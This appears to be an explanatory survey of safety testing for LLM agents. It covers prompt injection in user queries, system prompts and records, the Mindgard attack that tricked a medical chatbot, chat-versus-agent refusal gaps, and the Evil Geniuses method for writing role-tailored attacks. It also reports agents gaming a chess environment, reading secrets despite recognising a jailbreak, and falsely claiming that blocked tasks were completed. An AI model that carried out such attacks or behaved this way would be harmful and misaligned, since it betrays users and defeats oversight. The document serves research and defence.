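# Testing the Safety of LLM Agents with Role-Specific and Environment-Specific Adversarial Prompts

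## What is an LLM agent, and how can a prompt attack it?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on a very large body of text and generates language and computer code. In a chat product, the model answers a message and stops. An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on the results. For example, a chat model can explain how prescription renewals work, while an agent with the right tools can look up the prescription, draft the order and email the patient. Because an agent acts, its mistakes have consequences outside the conversation, so developers and outside researchers test agents by attacking them, mainly with adversarial prompts. An adversarial prompt is text written to make a model or agent act against its safety rules or its user's interests.

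*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the word "agent" from philosophy into computer science, where it came to mean an artificial entity that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts. The paper proposes the language model as the "brain" of such an entity. Security researchers now use a more practical definition. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system in which an LLM plans, uses tools, acts in an external environment and adapts to the feedback.

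### The parts of an agent

A pharmacy assistant that can read patient records, draft orders and send email is an invented example of an LLM agent, but it is close to a real one. In Utah, an AI agent made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs under a state pilot that *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes. The agent checks a national pharmacy database and can send a renewal to a local pharmacy, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and in July 2026 human doctors still reviewed every order.

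The pharmacy assistant starts each run with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message. The developers use it to define the agent's role, meaning its job, duties and authority. They instruct it to help staff with refills, draft orders but leave their release to a pharmacist, and disclose a record only to the patient and the treating clinic. A persona is an identity, such as a profession or character, assigned to a model apart from its task and tools. A chat model told to speak as a pharmacist has a persona, but it would also need duties and an order-drafting tool to have the role of a pharmacy assistant.

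To open a record, the model has to produce a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) writes a tool call as a pair consisting of the chosen tool and its input. The framework is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions. It runs the function and returns the result. The environment is everything the agent reads or changes while working, here the records, the order queue, the mailbox and any other agents it deals with.

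Suppose a staff member asks for a refill of a patient's blood pressure drug. The model requests the record, and the framework returns its text. The model reads that text and requests a draft order, and a confirmation comes back. It requests an email to the patient, then stops. The full record of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run is the trajectory. In symbols, each step of the loop is

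$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, u, \tau_{t-1})$$

where $a_t$ is the next action, $\pi$ is the model, $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's request and $\tau_{t-1}$ is the trajectory so far. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs. The action then changes the environment from $E_{t-1}$ to $E_t$ and produces an observation $o_t$, which joins the trajectory:

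$$(E_t, o_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Published descriptions of an agent differ in how they classify the system prompt. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the agent's persistent memory, together with user preferences and summaries of past conversations. *AgentSys* (2026) lists it separately, alongside the tool descriptions, the user's query and the trace of earlier steps. In both descriptions, the model chooses its next action from a single body of text with several writers, so an attacker who can write any part of that text can try to influence what the agent does.

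### Three places to put an attack

The simplest attack is in the user's request, $u$. For example, a user of the pharmacy assistant asks for an opioid order without a valid prescription and adds a story that makes the request sound routine. The user is the attacker and needs only an ordinary login. Security researchers call this black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send queries and see the outputs but cannot see the model's internals.

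Siu and colleagues distinguish several ways a user can misbehave. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, usually because the result would be harmful no matter who asked. A direct prompt injection asks for something that the operator's instructions forbid but that might be fine elsewhere. Their example is a customer who asks for a company's confidential pricing method, which an internal auditor could properly request. They also describe the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which a program acts on its own permissions instead of the user's. An agent with this flaw would give a customer a neighbour's medication list because the agent is allowed to open it, even though the customer has no right to see it.

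Researchers at the security firm Mindgard have already used this sort of attack on Doctronic's public chatbot. They fed it fake regulatory updates and got it to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The false authority suited a medical system, which handles rule changes routinely. The test did not involve the Utah deployment, and Doctronic responded that all its programs exclude controlled substances, regardless of what appears in a conversation.

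A second attack rewrites the role in $s$, the system prompt. For example, an attacker could change one line of the pharmacy assistant's instructions to let it release orders from a certain clinic without a pharmacist. The attacker must be able to change the agent's configuration, and could be a dishonest employee or contractor, an intruder in the framework, or the supplier of a ready-made prompt that the pharmacy adopts without reading closely. An attacker who can only read the system prompt has partial knowledge, or gray-box access. SC Media reported that Mindgard got Doctronic's chatbot to reveal its system prompt.

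Changing the system prompt requires the most access of the three attacks, but it also gives the planted text the highest priority. Developers train models to put system instructions above user instructions, and user instructions above tool results, so a false grant of authority in the system prompt has the same priority as the developer's own instructions. Shahriar and colleagues describe PARASITE, an attack that hides a conditional instruction in a harmless-looking system prompt. The model gives targeted misinformation when the condition holds and remains useful the rest of the time. Testers can also rewrite several roles at once, as the Evil Geniuses study did with teams of agents. A tester who controls the configuration can do all this in minutes, but that doesn't show how easily an outsider could.

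The third attack enters through $\tau$, in an observation. Suppose someone puts a note in a patient's record that instructs the assistant to email the record to an outside address. Days later, a staff member asks for a routine refill, the assistant opens the record, and the note becomes part of the text the model uses to pick its next action. This is indirect prompt injection, where the instruction is hidden in material the agent reads instead of being sent by its user. The attacker is a third party, perhaps a patient filling in an intake form or someone who has forged a letter from another clinic. They need no account with the assistant and no knowledge of the model, only a way to get text into a field the assistant will later read. The staff member has done nothing wrong and is a victim, as is the patient. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*,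 reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

Medical records contain many legitimate instructions, which makes indirect injection hard to define. A good assistant should follow a note that says "Check kidney function before renewing," even though it comes from outside the conversation. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an indirect injection only if it comes from a source without authority over the agent and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Emailing the record to a stranger would meet the second condition, but checking kidney function would not, because it serves the refill.

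One attack can also lead to another. SC Media noted that the altered OxyContin dose could enter a clinical note sent to a human clinician for approval, so a user's message could become part of a record that others rely on.

Attackers can also use other channels, including long-term memory, messages from other agents and the tools themselves, but research has focused on the user's query and the system prompt. These two channels accounted for 56.8% of the attacks that Shahriar and colleagues could classify by channel in their survey. They suspect researchers chose them for convenience, since the tests need no tools or simulated workplace. Of the 77 attack papers that stated the attacker's access, 51.9% assumed query access alone and another 27.3% assumed no access to the model at all.

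### Why fit the attack to the agent?

Attack prompts written for chatbots are easy to find, and a tester could replace the pharmacy assistant's system prompt with one. The model might well produce harmful output, but the assistant would also stop processing refills because its duties were in the old prompt, and a real pharmacy would notice within the hour. The test would show only that a broken agent is unsafe, which was already clear. An attack prompt written for the role keeps the assistant's duties and changes one thing it is authorized to do, so the assistant causes harm while still processing refills as usual.

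An agent's role also determines which actions count as harmful. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that queries a user's medical records while suggesting recipes. This is clearly a misuse of its access, but the same query would be routine for a health care agent. They conclude that a benchmark must specify the agent's role, task and deployment scenario, because nobody can evaluate the relevant security properties without them.

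To fit the environment, the planted note has to be in a field that the refill task opens, and it has to ask for something the agent's tools can do. An agent with no payment tool, for example, can't carry out an order to transfer money. The note should also look as if it belongs. A filter or a pharmacist may notice an emphatic command among terse clinical abbreviations but miss a line written in the style of a prescriber's comment.

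Tailoring an attack to an agent's role and environment takes knowledge, which the description of the attacker should include. A tester who has read the system prompt and studied the record format is simulating an insider, or an outsider who has researched the system. A casual attacker might succeed much less often. But a low score for a generic attack is weak evidence of safety, since the attack may have failed only because it wasn't tailored to the agent.

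### Counting successes

Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce the unsafe outcome:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\tau_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $\tau_i$ is the trajectory of attempt $i$, and the judge $J$ is a program, model or person that labels each run 1 if it was unsafe and 0 otherwise. If a tester plants the note in 200 runs and the assistant emails the record out in 30 of them, the ASR is 15%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for chat, where the judge sees one response to one prompt. With an agent, the judge needs the trajectory, because the agent can cause damage in a tool call and then, four steps later, send the user a polite closing message.

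Studies define a successful attack differently. When Mindgard published its findings, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that unsafe text "doesn’t authorize a prescription", in a statement carried by MedCity News (2026). The attack did produce a dangerous recommendation, but nobody has shown that it led to a dangerous prescription. The definition can change the measured success rate considerably. In WASP, a set of tests for web agents cited by Shahriar and colleagues, injected instructions diverted the agent in up to 85.7% of cases but achieved the attacker's whole goal in only 16.7%. The rate also depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 1.9% from one published judge and 7.7% from another on the same 520 responses from one chat model.

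Some studies run each attack once, while others run it many times and count a success if any run succeeds, which changes the quantity being measured. An attack that works with probability $p$ on a single try works at least once in $K$ independent tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a published case with 392 tries per request, where a 1% chance of success on each try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. For the pharmacy, the relevant figure depends on whether an attacker can keep submitting forged letters without anyone noticing.

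### Failures with no attacker

Agents also do unsafe things when nobody is attacking them. OS-Harm is a set of 150 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. The tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and misbehaviour by the model itself, and only the first two involve an attacker.

Siu and colleagues sort failures that involve no attacker by how far the agent has strayed. In capability misuse, the agent stays on its task but takes a step the task doesn't require, as when the pharmacy assistant opens a patient's psychiatric notes to renew an allergy spray. In task drift, the agent's run as a whole moves away from the task, as when the assistant is asked to renew one drug and starts revising the patient's other orders. In the most serious case, agentic misalignment, the agent pursues a goal of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. Steps that are harmless individually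 can also cause harm in combination, as when an agent copies a sensitive file into a shared folder and later opens that folder to everyone.

An agent can also fail by omission. If the assistant drafts a correct order but skips the allergy check its role requires, no single action in the trajectory looks wrong. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) treats such unfulfilled obligations as a safety problem in their own right. An agent can also use improper means to carry out an innocent instruction. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model, told to win against a strong chess engine, tampered with the game's environment in 88% of runs, though nobody had suggested cheating.

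An attack success rate (ASR) does not measure these failures, because they happen without an attack. To measure them, the tester has to run the agent on ordinary work and record how often the outcome is unsafe. This baseline rate is also needed to interpret the ASR. If the pharmacy assistant emails records to the wrong address in 4% of runs without a planted note and 15% of runs with one, the note accounts for only about 11 of those 15 percentage points.

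## Why does a model that refuses in chat still act unsafely as an agent?

Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, and by 2024 the leading models refused most of the ones that users stated plainly. But when researchers began comparing models in chat with agents built on them that year, they found that agents often did what the same model had refused to do in chat. For example, the model behind the pharmacy assistant would probably refuse, in chat, to help someone snoop on a neighbour's prescriptions, but the assistant might still open the neighbour's record when it has a tool that opens records.

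### Early evidence

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduces BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, each paired with a chat request of the same meaning. In chat, the tester might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number. The browser agent is also given an address and has to send the email. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat, but as a browser agent it attempted 74% of the tasks without a jailbreak. After the researchers reworded the remaining tasks by hand, the total rose to 98%.

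GPT-4o was one of the worst cases. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10% of the tasks as first written. All the agents ran in the OpenHands framework, and the same model can be more or less safe in another, so the 74% for GPT-4o may not hold elsewhere. The judge also counted failed attempts as well as successful ones.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks, from fraud to harassment, that usually require several tool calls in the right order. The tools are simulated and cause no real harm. The harm score gives partial credit for each part of a task the agent completes, so an agent that refuses immediately scores zero and one that tries but does the task badly scores low. Without any jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 scored 82% and refused 1% of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 48% and refused 49%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% and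 refused 85%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote 76 of the tasks as requests that a model could answer without tools, to compare agents with chat models. GPT-4o refused 73% of the chat versions and 50% of the agent versions. The gap was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 96% of the chat versions and 89% of the agent versions. With a jailbreak template, Claude's refusal rates fell to 73% for chat requests and 30% for agent tasks.

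Companies have since replaced all these models. Newer tests of models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still find a gap, but these tests differ too much from BrowserART and AgentHarm to show how much it has shrunk.

### Words and tool calls in the same run

In February 2026, two independent researchers ran a much larger experiment for about $120 in model fees (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026, *Mind the GAP*). They tested six models as agents in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each domain, the agent had four or five mock tools that returned made-up records. Seven scenarios contained a forbidden request, most of them using a familiar trick such as a claim of authority, an invented emergency or a persona that ignores rules. Two control scenarios contained legitimate requests.

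Every scenario ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt described the role and told the agent to use its tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced prompt added a paragraph on checking authorization before any tool call and explaining a refusal instead of going ahead. The tool-encouraging prompt told the agent to call the relevant tools before answering and to use all of them. With two wordings of each request, three levels of monitoring and three repetitions, this came to 17,420 usable runs, of which 13,533 were attacks.

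The GAP benchmark scores each run on what the agent did and on what it wrote. A run is TC-safe ("tool-call safe") if the agent never attempted a forbidden call. It is T-safe ("text safe") if the final message refuses and contains none of the personal data planted in the records. Two further measures combine these:

$$\text{GAP}(x) = \text{T-safe}(x) \land \neg\,\text{TC-safe}(x)$$

$$\text{LEAK}(x) = \neg\,\text{TC-safe}(x) \land \text{PII}(x)$$

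Here $x$ is a run, $\land$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and PII is true if the planted personal data appear in the agent's text. If the pharmacy assistant opens the neighbour's record and then writes that it cannot share patient information, the run is a GAP case. If it recites the medication list instead, the run is a LEAK. A model that never refuses in words has a GAP rate of zero but may still be dangerous.

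The table shows the share of attack runs that were TC-safe. The last column covers only runs in which the agent called at least one tool.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Neutral prompt, runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 15% |
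| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 11% |

Adding one paragraph to the system prompt greatly changed how safely the models acted. GPT-5.2's results varied by 57 percentage points between the safest and least safe prompts, and even Claude's varied by 21. Testing an agent under one system prompt can therefore give a badly misleading picture of its safety under another.

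Every model produced GAP cases. There were 219 under the safety-reinforced prompt, about 5% of the attack runs. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 gave text-safe answers in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. Someone who monitored only GPT-5.2's messages would have mistaken most of those 266 runs for successful refusals.

The scorer reads the final message, though, which comes after the tool calls, so some agents may have opened a record, noticed what was in it and then declined to pass it on. In a pharmacy, opening the record could still violate privacy, but it is better than handing over the contents. LEAK was also far more common than GAP in most models, so most of the failures were compliance without any refusal. Under the neutral prompt, GLM-4.7 leaked data in 57% of attack runs and refused in words after making a forbidden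 call in 7%.

### Domains, tool avoidance and blocking

Under the neutral prompt, the six models were TC-safe on average in 56% of employment runs, 54% of legal runs, 33% of runs in both pharmaceuticals and finance, 21% in infrastructure and 20% in education. Cartagena and Teixeira write that no model reverses this order, but their figures include exceptions, such as GPT-5.2, which was safe in 38% of infrastructure runs and 16% of pharmaceutical runs.

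The pharmaceutical agent, which helped monitor drug safety in a clinical trial, is the closest to the pharmacy assistant. Running on GPT-5.2, it was safe in 72% of runs under the safety-reinforced prompt and 2% under the tool-encouraging one. Legal work was among the safer domains overall, yet it accounted for 108 of the 219 GAP cases under the safety-reinforced prompt. Legal requests contain many words like "privileged" and "confidential", which seem to trigger a written refusal without stopping the tool call.

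Each domain had its own tools and its own definition of a forbidden call, so the results don't establish that education is inherently riskier than law. In four domains, any use of a data-access tool counted as forbidden, while in pharmaceuticals and infrastructure the scorer also checked which data the agent requested.

The main confound is that some models rarely used tools. Claude made no tool call in 74% of attack runs under the neutral prompt, compared with 7% for DeepSeek, and a run with no tool call automatically counts as TC-safe. The share of safe runs ranges from 21% to 80% across models, but only from 11% to 24% among runs with at least one tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about them.

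Excluding runs with no tool calls may make Claude look less safe than it is. An agent asked for records the user has no right to see should often make no tool calls, so this exclusion removes good refusals along with mere reluctance. In the remaining runs, the agent had already started to act. Because almost any call to a data tool broke the rules in most domains, a low score among those runs was almost guaranteed. Knowing how often each model uses its tools on legitimate requests would help, since a merely reluctant model would hold back there too, but that figure is missing. Claude made no forbidden calls in its 648 control runs, which is consistent with either good refusals or reluctance.

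The confound is strongest in DeepSeek's row of the table. Encouraging tool use raised DeepSeek's safe rate from 21% to 50%, but lowered the rate in every other model. The share of DeepSeek's runs with no tool call also rose, from 7% to 35%, and nobody knows why. Among runs with a tool call, its safe rate rose only from 14% to 22%.

The experiment also tested whether blocking changes behaviour. In a third of the runs, software outside the model stopped forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Under the neutral prompt, this cut the LEAK rate by 6 to 31 percentage points in all six models. The software did not detectably reduce attempts at forbidden calls. No model's TC-safe rate moved by more than 4.5 points from its rate in unmonitored runs, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 to 13 points.

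An agent learned of the block only when a call failed, so blocking had almost no chance to prevent the first attempt, and one attempt was enough for the run to count as unsafe. What agents do afterwards matters more to someone running a pharmacy, but Cartagena and Teixeira have only preliminary observations about this. Some agents stopped, some tried other tools, and a few reported that they had completed a task which the software had blocked.

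### The same request with and without tools

GAP compares an agent's words with its actions in one run, so it does not show what the same model would have done in plain chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two settings directly, using three matched versions of each request: one for chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools under jailbreak-style pressure. The requests came from finance, health care, education and law, and each of the five models received 384 harmful requests in all three versions.

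Their main measure is conditioned divergence, which starts from the requests that a model refused in chat and asks how many led to an unsafe call once the model had tools:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{number refused in chat and unsafe with tools}}{\text{number refused in chat}}$$

The denominator contains only refused requests, so a model cannot get a high score just by refusing little in chat. Without jailbreak-style pressure, $\Delta$ ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen had refused 75% of the harmful chat requests, one of the best rates in the group, so its chat results gave no sign of the problem. Model size did not predict $\Delta$ either. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), had a $\Delta$ of 23%.

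In one health care run, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not do this, cited privacy law and asked for a patient number. In the same response, it called the record tool, using a made-up patient number and a setting that included protected health information. This refusal therefore cannot have been a reaction to the record's contents.

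Tool reluctance affects these results as well, but Gupta and colleagues report how often models call tools on benign requests, which GAP does not. Command R called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Part of Command R's low divergence therefore comes from a general reluctance to use tools, which would leave an operator with unfinished refills.

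One weakness of the experiment is that it changes the prompt's wording and the model's access to tools at the same time. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool versions name the tool to use, which makes them more like orders. The experiment shows that refusal in chat fails to carry over to tool use, but it doesn't show that tool access alone is the cause.

### The refusal direction

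Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers and revises those lists through dozens of layers before it picks the next word. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful requests tend to land in a different region from benign ones, and the arrow from the average benign request to the average harmful request is called the refusal direction:

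$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

The two $\mu$ terms are the averages, and dividing by the length leaves only the direction. A new prompt's position along this direction is its refusal activation, a number that roughly measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing. The name comes from 2024 work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing this component largely stopped chat models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

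In four of the five models, the gauge read lower when tools were present than for the matching chat request. In all five, lower readings also predicted unsafe runs. A randomly chosen unsafe run had a lower reading than a randomly chosen safe one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

Prediction doesn't show cause, so the researchers tested for cause with activation patching. They ran a model on the tool version of a request and replaced its refusal signal with the one from the chat version. If a weakened refusal signal were the only cause, restoring it should have stopped the unsafe calls.

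| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls prevented by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |

Patching prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in every model except Gemma, which had few to begin with. When patching worked, the model mostly made no call instead of a safer one. Of the calls that patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction seems to influence whether a model acts but to have little effect on how carefully it acts.

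Many unsafe calls may have survived patching because refusal depends on several directions, or on other layers and other words in the prompt, so restoring one number at one layer repairs only part of the damage. The direction identified may also be the wrong one in some models. Removing it lowered refusals of harmful chat requests in Command R, Mistral and Llama, as the theory predicts, but raised them from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves the model's answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. For Qwen in particular, the failure of patching is weak evidence about refusal if the direction was measuring something else.

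Strengthening the signal beyond its chat level did not solve the problem. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that eliminated nearly all unsafe calls also eliminated 87% to 90% of the calls on benign requests, so the pharmacy's assistant would fail to make most legitimate renewals. A smaller increase worked better in Mistral, reducing unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing calls on benign ones.

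All of this evidence comes from five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method needs access to a model's internals, which companies generally don't give outsiders for their strongest systems. Llama, the largest of the five, was also the only one in which tools did not lower the refusal reading. So there is little basis for applying this explanation to today's leading models.

### Tools that only examine pictures

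*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) studies multimodal models, which take images as well as text. A typical request pairs a photograph of a pickpocket at work with a question about how to do the same. The tools let the model zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it. None of these tools can hurt anyone, so any harm would come from the model's written answer.

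All 11 models refused less often when they had tools. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the share that a model failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo. These gaps are smaller than those in BrowserART, but the models tested include much newer ones. Google's own agentic version of Gemini 3 Flash, tested unmodified, failed to refuse 48% of the requests, compared with 33% for the ordinary version.

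Takehi and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is context dilution. As tool results accumulate, the original request becomes a smaller part of what the model reads, which obscures its harmful purpose. To test this, they gave a model tools and repeated requests it had refused without them. The model almost always refused again if it called no tools, and failed more often with each additional call.

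This evidence is weaker than it looks because the number of calls may reflect a decision to comply as much as cause it. A model that is going to refuse does not need to examine the picture five times. In a second test that avoids this problem, the researchers inserted the original request and image again just before the final answer, and failures fell by 7.6% on average. This supports the dilution explanation, though repeating the request may simply prompt the model to reconsider.

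The other explanation is displaced safety focus, in which the model becomes occupied with reporting what its tools found. Takehi and colleagues compared how refusals began, using only requests that a model refused both with and without tools. Without tools, 56% opened with a direct refusal and 26% with a safety concern. With tools, 52% opened by describing the image. The style did change, but these runs all ended safely, and a model that has just inspected a photograph has more to describe. Nobody has shown that answers that open with a description are more likely to end in compliance.

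Using a tool mattered, but the content it returned did not. When researchers gave models a fake zoom tool that returned the whole image unchanged, the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool. This rules out the explanation that models fail because zooming crops out the part of the picture that reveals the harmful purpose.

### Weighing the causes

Long context probably makes the problem worse in long runs, as the repeated-request test suggests, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before each chat request, roughly imitating the clutter a browser agent reads, and only Gemini complied noticeably more often. The gap also appeared with very little context, when Gupta and colleagues tested models on a single response with no earlier steps.

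The content of the earlier conversation might matter more than its length, but a lingering jailbreak explains little of Qwen3-14B's unsafe behaviour. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) paused eight open-weight agents partway through tasks that contained one unauthorized action. They resumed each agent twice from the same point, once with a neutral reminder and once with a reminder to check safety and permissions. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorized action both times in 86% of cases, while the newer Qwen3.6-27B did so in 1%. Half the cases had a jailbreak earlier in the conversation and half had a harmless message in its place, so to reach 86% overall, Qwen3-14B must have failed in at least 70% of the cases with no jailbreak. It also diverged most in the matched triples, and it seems generally ready to carry out whatever the task contains.

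There is stronger evidence that pressure to finish the task makes agents less safe. Agent developers write system prompts that push the model to act. The AgentHarm prompt, for instance, tells it not to ask the user any follow-up questions. In the GAP benchmark, encouragement to use tools made five of six models less safe. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 49% to 83%. Asking it only to reason about its planned calls before acting raised the rate to 62%.

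But the gap remains when the pressure is low. In the multimodal study, a minimal prompt that only made the tools available raised failures by 3.8 points in the five proprietary models, nearly as much as the full agent prompt did. Among the models in the matched triples, jailbreak-style pressure clearly raised divergence only in Qwen and Mistral.

The remaining explanation is safety training itself, which has taught refusal mainly by rewarding good text. Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, so this training improves the tool calls less. Their most suggestive evidence is that GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real social security number into a tool call. AgentHarm also contains a hint of this separation. Some companies let developers force a model to respond with a tool call, which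 removes the usual place for a refusal. With that setting on, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate fell from 84% to 63% and its harm score tripled to 34%.

However, the rest of the data does not fit a strict separation between what a model writes and the tool calls it makes. The safety-reinforced prompt made tool calls safer in all six GAP models, by 15 to 42 points, so written safety instructions do affect tool calls. Most of the chat models in BrowserART still refused when testers gave them tools outside a browser agent. In the multimodal study, the written answers themselves got worse.

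In many unsafe runs, the model also explicitly recognizes the danger. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as a jailbreak, resolved not to play along, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary. By a rough keyword count, Claude noted a risk and proceeded anyway in 87% of its unsafe runs. SafePro, which tests agents in professional jobs, found a similar gap between recognizing harm and refusing it.

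A looser version of the training explanation fits better. Kumar and colleagues suggest that refusal training consists mostly of short exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful, with few examples of an agent partway through a browser task. On this account, the model has learned to refuse in situations that resemble its training, and agent work resembles it less as tools, instructions and earlier steps accumulate. Task pressure and long context add to the unfamiliarity, which would explain why each has some effect but neither is necessary. Training a model to refuse within realistic agent runs would directly test whether this closes the gap. None of these studies did that, although Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that the rules they used to score forbidden calls could also supply the reward for such training.

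## How can attacks be fitted to each role in a team of agents?

The experiments described so far tested one agent at a time. Developers also build teams in which several agents, each with its own system prompt, divide a job and pass work to one another. The pharmacy could run an intake agent that reads requests, a drafting agent that prepares orders and a checking agent that reviews them. A tester has to choose which agent's role to rewrite and find out whether one corrupted agent makes the others misbehave.

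The approach goes back to *Evil Geniuses* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which attacked three multi-agent frameworks: CAMEL, in which two agents talk to each other, and MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitate software companies with five and seven agents respectively. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI replaced both models long ago, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but researchers still use the method and study the questions it raised.

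### A loop that writes the attacks

Evil Geniuses is a team of three agents. The writer takes an existing role from the target, such as ChatDev's chief product officer, and rewrites it to encourage harm while keeping the original duties. The reviewer checks that the new role is clear and still fits the old one. The tester gives the role to the target, sends it a harmful question and checks whether the attack worked. If either check fails, the draft and both responses go back to the writer, who tries again.

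Let $w_t$ be the draft in round $t$, $S(w_t)$ the reviewer's response to it and $T(w_t)$ the result of the trial run. The loop stops at the first round in which both checks come out positive:

$$D_s(S(w_t)) = 1 \;\land\; D_h(T(w_t)) = 1$$

Here $D_s$ checks for suitability and $D_h$ checks for harm. If no draft passes within a fixed maximum number of rounds, the loop stops and outputs the last draft.

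The reviewer is included because agents in a team depend on each other's output. If the pharmacy's drafting agent stopped producing orders in the usual form, the checking agent would have nothing to check.

Tian and colleagues tested the contribution of each part of the loop by removing that part. The table shows how often the target did not refuse.

| Version of the loop | GPT-4 alone | ChatDev |
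|---|---|---|
| Writer only | 37.5% | 40.3% |
| Writer and reviewer, no tester | 44.4% | 47.2% |
| Writer and tester, no reviewer | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| All three | 68.1% | 93.1% |

The four percentages reported for GPT-3.5 mix results from two sets of requests. Two are possible only with a set of 520 requests, while the other two are consistent with a set of 72.

The tester matters most because it lets the writer discard failed drafts and try again. Against GPT-3.5 alone, the attacks that rewrote an agent's role got past refusal for 39.6% of requests at first and 97.5% after more rounds. The higher figure is the chance that at least one of many drafts works.

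The reviewer's contribution bears more directly on whether an attack should fit the role. Adding the reviewer raised success against ChatDev by 17 percentage points, but by only 7 against GPT-4 alone, where there is no teamwork to disrupt. We would expect this if a good fit keeps the team working. But with 72 questions in each condition, the difference between the two gains could easily be chance.

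### Attacks on the company and attacks on its staff

A system-level attack rewrites the description that all the agents share, which in ChatDev sets out what kind of company they work for. An agent-level attack rewrites the roles of individual agents, changing an agent's character while keeping its core functions. In the pharmacy, a system-level attack would change the stated purpose of the whole service, while an agent-level attack might change only the drafting agent's instructions.

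Tian and colleagues used AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and a set of their own. Because AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, they made their set by filtering it, adding new questions and sorting the result into 12 categories, such as financial crime and malicious code. The counts in their appendix add up to 72 questions.

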